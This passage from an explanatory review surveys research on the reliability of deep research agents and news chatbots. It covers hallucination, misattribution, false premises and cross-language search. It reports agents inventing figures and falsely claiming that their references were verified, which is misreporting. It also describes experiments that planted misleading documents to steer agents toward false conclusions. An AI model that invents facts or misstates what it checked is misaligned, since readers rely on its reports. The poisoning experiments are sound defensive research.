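While Hirsch and colleagues traced single sentences, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined whole research trajectories, meaning everything an agent planned, retrieved and concluded while producing its report. The study covered commercial agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source one from Salesforce. Because the commercial products don't provide full logs, the researchers reconstructed the trajectories from what each website displayed while the agent worked.

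The 100 tasks were chosen to provoke errors. Seventy-five were the questions on which two other agents had hallucinated most, and the other 25 were altered so that no correct answer existed. The error rates are therefore probably higher than in everyday use. Between 9.8% (Perplexity) and 15.1% (Grok) of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. For another 7.5% (OpenAI) to 21.4% (Salesforce), the cited page didn't support the claim but another page the agent had retrieved did. These figures include interim findings as well as claims in the final report.

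Agents also ignored parts of the question. OpenAI's agent failed to address 4.2% of the conditions users set, and Salesforce's failed to address 28.5%. In policy work, such a condition might be "only statements since March" or "only members of the committee". An agent that ignores the date condition can produce a brief that cites every statement correctly but includes some that are out of date.

Zhan and colleagues found that agents used far more of what they retrieved early in a search than of what they retrieved later, even when the later material was more relevant. They call this an anchor effect. Some of it may be harmless, since late searches often just confirm details. But readers of a weekly brief have reason to check whether the agent included Friday's speeches or settled on a story from Monday's coverage.

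The agents also favoured repeated information. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and found that, among the most relevant quarter of the groups, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. Twenty newspapers reprinting one agency story would form a large group, while a regional union's own statement would form a small one. However, a group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so large groups had more chances to count, which may explain some of the nine-point gap.

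Early errors can spread, because an agent may plan its next search around something it has made up. Zhan and colleagues emphasise this danger, but found that only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier hallucination. When one error led to others in Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, the original error occurred in the first third of the search in more than 57% of cases. This is a reason for analysts who can see an agent's interim findings to check the first few most carefully.

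### Filling gaps with invented content

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) tried to measure how often agents fill gaps with invented content. The team built FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items, and sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The most common type, at 19% of failures, was professional-looking content with no factual support, followed by not gathering enough outside information, at 16%. These are shares of all failures, so they don't show how many reports contained inventions. The systems date from 2025 and include Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research.

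An agent that cannot access a database it planned to use often keeps its plan and fills the section with invented content, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. One report gave an investment fund's return as exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, although such figures are not public. Another included 24 references and a claim that all had been verified, but several of the links were dead. In policy monitoring, the inaccessible source is more likely to be a newspaper behind a paywall or a ministry website that blocks automated visitors.

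Part of the OPPO team's evidence that missing sources lead agents to invent content is that poor retrieval and invented content tended to occur together, but difficult tasks could cause both. A direct test would be to run the same task twice, once with a key source blocked.

The 25 unanswerable questions from Zhan and colleagues come closer to such a test, because an honest agent could only report that it had found no answer. Gemini's agent did so for none of the questions, Grok's for 8%, OpenAI's for 28%, Perplexity's for 32%, Qwen's for 72% and Salesforce's for 80%. The high rates for Qwen and Salesforce don't show that their agents were careful, because neither correctly answered any of the 25 comparable questions that did have answers. An agent that rarely commits to an answer will do well on unanswerable questions, so a test of this kind needs both kinds of question.

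Current models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that lets models decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October the firm's figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Newer versions don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

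These figures come from a question-answering test, so a 59% rate does not mean that 59% of a brief is invented. The rate also leaves out how much a model knows, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. A model that can answer 80 of 100 questions and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers, while one that can answer 40 and guesses on a quarter of the rest gives 15. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A research agent can also look up what its model doesn't know, so the guessing rate matters when the search finds nothing. Nobody has yet shown how closely the rate predicts what an agent writes in that case.

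### One misleading document

The errors in all these experiments began inside the agent, but an error can also begin with an incorrect source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this with 100 research tasks and a set of credible-looking documents, each supporting a conclusion they had confirmed was false. They added the documents only to the material available to the agents and published nothing on the web.

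Reports reached the false conclusion only when a misleading document was present. In that case, an average of 54.7% of reports did so across two open-source agents, each run on three different models. The rate was 27% for Gemini Deep Research, the only commercial product tested. Reports that quoted or rebutted the conclusion without endorsing it were not counted.

Before the experiment, five models with web search, including the three that ran the open-source agents, judged every false document misleading when that was their only task. The models often missed the falsehoods while writing a long report. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the document was there from the start and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing. Researching further after first seeing the document probably gives an agent some chance to find contrary evidence.

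Zhu and colleagues also tested two safeguards on one of the open-source agents. One was an instruction to verify evidence, and the other was a second agent that checked the report claim by claim. Without safeguards, the agent adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports. With one or both, it did so in 15–62%, depending on the model and which safeguards were used. For one model, using both worked slightly worse than using either alone, possibly because the checking agent could find the same false document.

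*DRNOISE* (2026) found a similar effect with a stricter design. Its agents answered 100 questions twice from the same collection of records, the second time with one false summary added. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without the summary. GPT-5.4 fell from 82% to 16%, although it retrieved at least one truthful record in every run the researchers examined. It also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the relevant records, it got 91 of 100 questions right despite the false summary. GPT-5.4 could usually work out the truth from the evidence, but it tended to stop looking once it had a ready answer.

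The questions in *DRNOISE* make this mistake especially likely. No truthful document stated the answer, so the agent had to piece it together from several records, whereas the false summary gave an answer in one line. When the researchers added a truthful document that stated the answer directly, accuracy under the same conditions rose from 12% to 63%. An agent checking a ministry's position on a bill can often find a plain statement from the ministry, so the risk should be smaller. The risk is greater for questions such as how many members of a party have opposed the bill, where the evidence is spread over dozens of speeches and a single mistaken news article or AI-generated page may give a total.

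### From open agents to commercial ones

Commercial agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Research, often divide the work in similar ways, so their reports may contain the same types of error as those from open systems. Researchers who tested both kinds of system found some of the same errors. Gemini's agent adopted false conclusions, as the open agents did, and all five commercial agents in the study by Zhan and colleagues made unsupported claims.

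Error rates measured in open systems can't be used to estimate the rate for a commercial product with a different model and search engine. The three open systems in the study by Hirsch and colleagues have similar designs, but their orchestrators' error rates ranged from 17% to 93%. The effect of additional misleading documents can also differ between systems. They made little difference to the open agents, but Gemini's rate doubled from 27% to 54% when it received three misleading documents instead of one.

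Another weakness of that comparison is that Zhu and colleagues supplied the documents as the user's files, because they couldn't change what Gemini's own search returned. An agent might reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a web page. Zhan and colleagues also depended on what companies chose to display, and Grok's website did not show the planning stage.

An analyst without access to the logs can still test a commercial agent by asking it to summarise two committee hearings, one real and one that never took place. The agent should summarise the real hearing and report that it found no trace of the other. If it summarises both, its Monday brief may also fail to show where sources are missing.

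## Tests on current news

A Monday brief is mostly about recent events, so the model has to find and understand new reports. Most tests of this skill use ordinary chatbots with web search, not deep research agents. Two of the largest tests seem to contradict each other. In one, journalists found a serious fault in 45% of answers about the news. In the other, the best chatbots correctly answered about 95% of questions about stories less than a day old.

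### Journalists grade whole answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the journalists' results from a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, they put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results describe the assistants as they were in 2025.

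The organisers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and did not select them for difficulty. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the blocks for the test. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

- Accuracy: are the facts right, and do direct quotes match the source and name the right speaker?
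- Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims?
- Opinion and fact: can the reader tell them apart?
- Editorialisation: did the assistant add a value judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster?
- Context: does a non-expert get enough information and enough points of view to understand the issue?

On each criterion the journalist could find no issues, some issues or significant issues, meaning ones that could materially mislead the user. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The assistants differed mainly in their sourcing:

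| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34% instead of 45%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54% it credited a source in a way readers couldn't verify, for example by writing "according to RTVE and other sources" without linking to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that when Gemini was asked to use a particular broadcaster's sources, it may have named the broadcaster without using its articles. If so, the wording of the test caused some of the errors, and an analyst who asks for "official sources only" may have the same problem.

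The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant problems in 18–22% of answers. Many of these answers were out of date. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Gemini also named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. Other answers left out something essential. ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 analysed weather disasters. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

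The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, each of which rated only about 120 answers. Assistants may work better in some languages, but some journalists probably also graded more strictly than others. The EBU tried to make the grading consistent and warns that the study was not designed to compare countries.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the BBC's share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This suggests improvement, but the comparison is rough. The first round covered 362 answers and used paid versions of three of the four assistants, while the second covered 237 answers and probably had fewer questions about breaking stories. In its press release, the EBU (2025) mentioned plans to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later international round appears to have come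 out by December 2026.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since begun its own series of human-graded tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation around sensitive civic topics. But some models presented outdated policies as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An analyst following a bill in one of several national or regional parliaments could encounter the same kind of error.

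### Fourteen kinds of sourcing error

A companion document, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the sourcing errors into 14 kinds. Some answers give no sources, or none for a key claim. Others give far too many or too few, or cite pages that are irrelevant, out of date, satirical, partisan or poorly edited. A suitable page may not contain the claim, or may be hard to check because it is behind a paywall or in a language the user can't read. The remaining kinds involve invented pages and false statements about who published what.

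When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked ChatGPT why people hate Tesla, the answer linked to RTP articles that RTP's web team confirmed did not exist. The team's confirmation is better evidence of invention than the archive test in the automated audits, because a publisher can check its own records for pages that no archive saved.

In one of the toolkit's examples of misattribution, Deutsche Welle (DW), the German international broadcaster, asked Gemini whether Trump was starting a trade war. Gemini repeatedly credited DW and gave the months in which DW had supposedly reported on particular tariffs, but it linked to the American network CBS. An automated check could miss this error, because the link works and the CBS page may well support the statement about tariffs. A reader will notice it only by comparing the outlet named in the text with the one behind the link.

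Assistants also claimed that a broadcaster had not covered a story when it had. In one answer, Perplexity found nothing in the Georgian broadcaster's coverage about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. The EBU lists this as an error of logic. An agent would make the same error in a policy brief if it found no statement from a ministry and reported that the ministry had no objections.

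### Questions from the same day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested single facts. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026 they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned these into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a specific detail such as a figure, a place or a quote. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, choosing from five options:

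| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little. The answer options helped all the models. Without web search, chatbots got 51–61% of the questions from the US and Canada service right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

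Suzgun and colleagues ran one day's questions in April 2026 with and without the five answer options to measure how much the options helped. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. It fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Three LLM judges graded the free-form answers and all gave the same grade on 95% of them, but no human checked their grades. The lower figure is more relevant to analysts, who don't give an agent five possible answers.

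Search problems caused 71.5% of the 1,497 errors in the main test. In 38.8% of all errors the chatbot found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it found a page on the right topic that gave different details. The exact split is uncertain because the three language models that sorted the errors all agreed on only about half of them.

This result differs from that of Hirsch and colleagues, who traced most errors in long reports to the components that write the text. Answering a short factual question takes little writing, so the main task is finding the right page. Their method also could not count failed searches. An agent that writes a long brief can fail at both searching and writing.

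Some answers counted as errors may have been true. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime sources give 10–12%, so a chatbot that answered from those sources contradicted the article but may still have been correct. In policy work, this is a problem when someone asks which figure a minister used, because an agent might give a more common figure instead.

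Only 23 errors came from losing a qualifier, such as whether a measure was "proposed" or "enacted", and 67 came from attributing a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place. These are small shares of the total, but either mistake could ruin an item in a brief about a bill.

### How 45% faulty and 95% correct can both be true

One study graded long answers and the other graded multiple-choice questions. A long answer has more chances to be wrong because it makes more claims. If an answer makes ten factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. About four in ten such answers would therefore contain at least one error.

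The journalists also penalised faults that did not affect scores on the multiple-choice test, where a chatbot that picked the right option got full marks even if it cited nothing or linked to an irrelevant page. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues in the EBU study. In that study, 80% of answers had no significant accuracy problem, compared with the 71% that chatbots scored on free answers in 2026. The questions were too different for this to show a decline, but most of the apparent conflict between the results disappears when only accuracy is compared and chatbots answer without being given options.

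Journalists can also be strict about wording. One objected when ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience", because the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". A multiple-choice test can't detect such differences unless a question covers them.

The systems also differed, since the EBU tested free products in mid-2025 and Suzgun and colleagues mostly tested stronger models released later. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model behind ChatGPT in the EBU study, came last in the 2026 test, 16 points behind the next model. The journalists would probably have rated newer models higher, but neither study shows by how much.

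The graders' employers also have a stake in the outcome. The EBU report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content, and the EBU press release says members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Bad results help the broadcasters' case, and graders had to use judgement to separate "some" issues from "significant" ones. However, a broadcaster's own staff are best placed to tell whether it published a quote, and readers can check many of the published examples themselves. The employers' stake is a reason to treat the 45% with caution, but not to dismiss the errors.

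### Elections and foreign policy

A third study covers topics closer to policy monitoring. In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other news topics. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* lists factual accuracy, neutrality and source quality as the criteria. AI judges graded the answers, after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

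About 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality. 35% of foreign policy answers cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state, such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. Such citations are sometimes appropriate, since an analyst who wants China's official position needs Chinese state media. But Forum AI also found Claude citing Global Times on what form of government the United States has.

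The most widely reported result was that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. So about 54% must have failed only on bias or sources, and those judgments depend more on how the grader defines a failure. As in the EBU study, the overall failure rate is more than twice the rate of factual problems.

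Another reason for caution is that the judges disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, more than the 9% error rate they found for ChatGPT. The 9% could be far from the true rate, although the judges alone are unlikely to explain the large gap between ChatGPT and Grok. Forum AI also has an interest in the result, because such findings make the evaluation technology it builds more attractive. Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

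In one error that is easy to imagine in a policy brief, Claude attributed two quotes about the Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. The source, the American broadcaster NPR, had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. A program that only checks whether quotes appear on the source page would have missed this.

### Lower accuracy in Hindi

In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots got 79.3% of the Hindi questions right and between 88.9% and 91.3% in each of the other five languages. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, so the gap isn't due to one weak model.

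Suzgun and colleagues attribute the errors on Hindi questions mainly to search. The chatbots wrote and reasoned well in Hindi, but often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page with different details. They cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions.

The use of English sources may partly explain the lower accuracy on Hindi questions, but it can't explain all of it. English Wikipedia supplied only 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, compared with 2.2% for the most cited Hindi outlet. English Wikipedia was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was about ten points higher. Search engines may cover Hindi pages less well, which would leave the chatbots with fewer alternatives.

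The design of the test may have widened the gap. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not remove it. All queries also came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English results. Separating these causes requires experiments that change only the language.

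### Questions with a false premise

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. Suzgun and colleagues imitated this by changing one fact in questions from the US and Canada service. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's figure, 53%, came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The chatbots could choose one of five answers or "Insufficient information to answer".

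The four chatbots in this test had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same service. With a false premise, their accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%:

| Chatbot | Correct final answer | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The second column is probably more useful to an analyst than the first. The paper treats declining to answer as the correct response, so a chatbot that pointed out that the question named the wrong organisation and then chose 53% would count as wrong, even though it gave the analyst the needed correction. This may explain why Claude noticed most of the false premises but got fewer than half the answers right. GPT-5's result is bad on either measure, because it accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

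The test used about 100 questions per chatbot, all in English and all written to mislead. It doesn't measure how often chatbots give wrong answers when a user makes an ordinary mistake.

A newer experiment, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had better results. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, they asked a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

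Newer models may be part of the reason, but the task was also easier. Half of the questions contained no false assumption. The stories were also well-known propaganda, and fact-checkers may already have published corrections that a chatbot could find. Fact-checkers do not publish corrections of an analyst's mistaken beliefs about legislative details, such as which committee amended a clause.

NPR counted mixed answers as failures. In one, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that questions like those in the test are rare in normal use. NPR also found that the chatbots challenged the false stories more often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines did. That comparison matters as much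 as the failure rate to an analyst who would otherwise do a quick web search.

The choice of model can also matter. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal can leave a gap in a brief on Chinese policy, though it does not directly mislead the analyst.

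### Asking about a policy debate

Policy briefs usually deal with open-ended questions, more like those in the EBU study than those in a multiple-choice test. An answer to "What are the main objections to the AI bill?" can be accurate but incomplete. In the EBU study, Copilot cited an article based on a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 US midterms, also found incomplete and inconsistent answers to voters' questions, even as accuracy improved.

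Because the models are strong on single facts, an analyst can ask separately about the facts a brief depends on, such as whether the committee has voted, who the minister is now, and whether the amendment has been adopted or only proposed. The answers are quick to check against official records and would expose some of the outdated claims in the brief. Checking everything is rarely practical, as journalists in the EBU study sometimes needed several hours to check one answer.

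Questions that begin with "why" need care. If an analyst asks, "Why did the unions drop their opposition to the bill?" and the unions never did, the agent may find reasons that sound convincing. It is safer to ask first what the unions' position is and whether it has changed, and to request a dated source for each answer.

The same problem can arise later in a prompt that runs every Monday. An analyst might correctly write an instruction to report what "the digital minister, Ms Novak" said about the bill. If a reshuffle then replaces her, the prompt contains a false premise, and the agent may go on attributing the ministry's statements to her.

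## Experiments on search across languages

All six chatbots in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues did worst in Hindi, but the test could not separate the possible causes. An agent that covers a debate in Hindi must read the language, choose to search in it, and use the Hindi pages it finds even when English pages cover the same subject. Other experiments come closer to testing these abilities one at a time, though none of them used questions about AI policy.

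### Reading evidence in another language

In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the questions in English and changed the language of the evidence. Their test, Cross-Lingual BrowseComp-Plus, uses 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of documents. People had already marked which documents support each answer. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to translate the supporting documents into 11 languages, including Chinese, German, Japanese and Zulu. In the main version, all the evidence for a question is in one language, which is English for about a twelfth of the questions. Bilingual experts rated a sample of the translations above 4 out of 5 on average in every language.

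To test reading alone, the researchers gave three models all the supporting documents, a condition they call "oracle retrieval". In a separate test, the models had to find the documents themselves with a search tool. These are the shares of correct answers with the strongest of the five tools:

| Model | Documents supplied, English | Documents supplied, translated | Own search, English | Own search, translated |
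|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 77.6% | 32.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 85.3% | 38.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 93.9% | 89.2% | 38.6% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 64.7% | 42.3% |

The models scored 5 to 13 points lower when they read translated documents. When they also had to search, translation lowered their scores by 21 to 23 points. The three smaller models lost more than half of their correct answers, and DeepSeek lost about a third. Search recall, the share of supporting documents that the searches returned, fell from 73% to 54% for DeepSeek and from 43–48% to 24–29% for the others. These models can mostly read the languages in the test, but they often don't find the pages they need.

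The other documents in the collection stayed in English, so each translated document competed with English ones on similar subjects. In 248 cases, GPT-OSS-120B gave citations, but none to a supporting document. In two thirds of these, its searches had returned no supporting document, and it cited English pages on a related subject instead. An agent writing a policy brief would make the same mistake if it failed to find a Chinese draft rule and cited an English news story about the rule instead.

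The type of search tool also matters. DeepSeek found 3% of the supporting documents in Chinese with a traditional keyword search, compared with 57% with the strongest tool, which matches texts by meaning across languages. English keywords rarely appear in Chinese documents, so searching in Chinese would probably help a lot, but the experiments did not include agents instructed to do so.

Raising the effort setting recovered little of the lost accuracy. At its highest setting, GPT-OSS-20B made about 29 searches per question and answered 15.2% correctly when the evidence was translated. It got the same score on the English collection at its lowest setting, with two searches per question. Translating the question and instructions into the language of the evidence lowered accuracy by another five to six points for the two GPT-OSS models, even when they had all the documents. An analyst using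 similar models may therefore do better to write the instructions in English and ask the agent to search in the local language.

Comparisons between individual languages are less reliable. DeepSeek answered 51% of questions correctly when the evidence was in Chinese and 20% when it was in Japanese, but each language had only about 70 questions, and the questions differed between languages. The researchers also ran each test only once. The tests did not include Hindi.

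### Choosing which languages to search in

In *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Wikidata, the free database of facts behind Wikipedia, to build 200 questions that require searches in several languages. One of them, in simplified form, asks which country a town is in, given that it has a church named after the Archangel Gabriel and that a monk was born in a village in its territory. The town is Čelinac, in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Wikidata has the church's name only in French and the monk's name only in Serbian.

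French and Serbian are therefore this question's minimum language cover, the smallest set of languages that gives the agent a name for everything it has to find. Let *N(e)* be the set of languages in which a hidden person, place or thing *e* has a name. The minimum cover is the smallest set that contains at least one language from *N(e)* for every *e*. In the example, *N*(church) is {French} and *N*(monk) is {Serbian}, so no single language is enough. Every question in the benchmark needs at least two languages, and about 80% need exactly two. The things that make these languages necessary have no English or Chinese name in the database.

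Ten models answered each question in three versions: English, Chinese and a third language related to part of the evidence. All of them searched with Google. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an average accuracy of 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 33.8%. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by the first point at which the search had failed:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
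|---|---|
| The agent stayed in the question's language or in English | 5.8% |
| It switched to a language outside the cover | 22.2% |
| It used some of the needed languages but not all | 37.8% |
| It used all of them but missed part of the evidence | 32.3% |
| It came across strong evidence for the answer but still got it wrong | 1.9% |

In 65.7% of errors, the agent had not covered the needed languages (the first three rows, allowing for rounding). Fewer than half of these errors came from searching only in English (the first row). Usually, the agent tried other languages but chose the wrong ones or stopped too early. On a question that needed Dutch and Ukrainian, for example, Claude made 36 searches in Ukrainian and none in Dutch. Telling it to "search in other languages too" would not have fixed this, because it was already doing so.

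The 5.8% figure doesn't rule out a bias towards English, though. A single search in a needed language moves a failed attempt from the first row to the third, even if the agent then returns to English. After reaching a needed language, agents typically made 41% of their remaining searches in English in unsuccessful attempts, compared with 34% in successful ones. The benchmark also makes it obvious that English searches won't work, because important names don't exist in English. In policy monitoring, an English search about a Chinese draft law returns plenty of news stories, so the agent has less reason to try Chinese. Agents may therefore stay in English more often when monitoring policy than they did in this test.

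Missing languages did not necessarily cause all the errors in the 65.7% figure. The researchers sorted the successful attempts in the same way, and judging by their figures, roughly seven in ten of these had not covered the needed languages either. An agent can sometimes find an English page about a church that has no English name in Wikidata, or reach the answer by another route. Still, searches in the needed languages made up a median of 25% of searches in successful attempts and 14% in unsuccessful ones, though some of that difference may come from easier questions.

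Asking the question in the third language changed the type of error more than the accuracy. In matched comparisons, accuracy changed by less than two points. Incomplete covers fell from 51% of errors to 14%, while wrong languages rose from about 15% to 34%. Some of the choices counted as wrong were reasonable. One question was about a church in Krasyliv, a town in Ukraine, but its minimum cover was Dutch and Polish. Claude made 47 searches in Ukrainian when given the Polish version, and these counted as a wrong language.

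### Citing the sources it has found

An agent that has found a page in another language may still not cite it. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026, first published in September 2025) tested this in *Linguistic Nepotism* by showing models the same document in different languages. They took 270 everyday questions, each with a small set of relevant English documents, and had OpenAI's o3 write short reports with numbered citations. After checking that the cited documents supported the text, they kept 792 statements, each with one correct citation.

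The test itself is a kind of fill-in-the-blank exercise. The model receives the question, all the documents and one statement that ends with an opening bracket, and has to predict the number of the document that belongs there. The researchers then translate only the correct document and repeat the test. The statement and the other documents stay the same, so any fall in accuracy must come from the translation. These are results for the three largest of the six models:

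| Language of the correct document | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| French | 76.0% | 79.0% | 77.4% |
| Chinese | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Arabic | 72.6% | 78.4% | 67.3% |
| Bengali | 65.4% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 54.7% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

The drop was 7 to 9 points for French and 12 to 28 for Swahili. The largest drop in the study was 38 points, for the small model Aya 23 with Swahili. The researchers call this a preference for English, but a model that reads Swahili badly will struggle to match a Swahili document to a statement, so the drops probably reflect both preference and reading ability. Machine translation may also add errors, although the researchers found no meaningful link between translation quality and the size of the drop.

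Models also do not always prefer documents in English. When the researchers translated the questions, models did best in 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language if the correct document was in the language of the question and the rest were in English. In another test, the model had one relevant and one irrelevant document. It cited the relevant one less often when that document was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English.

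All six models are open, date from 2024 or 2025, and are much smaller than those behind the leading commercial agents. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, tests three small open models and larger ones, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model received two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When only the non-English article contained the answer, the larger models found it about equally often whether the question was in English or in the other language. The small models did 12 to 18 points worse with English questions.

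The results were very different when the researchers altered a detail, such as a date or a name, so that the two articles disagreed. All eight models tended to give the answer from the article in the language of the question. In one version of the test, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's answer to 77% of the English questions but to 20% of the same questions asked in the other language. The models had no good way to tell which article was right, so the best response would have been to report the disagreement. An analyst who asks only in English may never learn that the local press gives a different date for a vote.

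Language can affect which search results reach the model. Many systems use a "reranker", a program that sorts search results by relevance and passes on the top few. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers favour documents in English and in the language of the query. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, dispute part of this finding. In a standard set of test questions, English Wikipedia contained the necessary passage for 73% of queries, while six other editions contained it for less than 2% each. A search tool may therefore return mostly English pages because those pages contain the answers. After a statistical correction for this and similar factors, most of the English preference disappeared, leaving mainly a preference for documents in the language of the query. Both studies give an analyst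 who wants Chinese documents a reason to search in Chinese.

### Spanish pages from Washington

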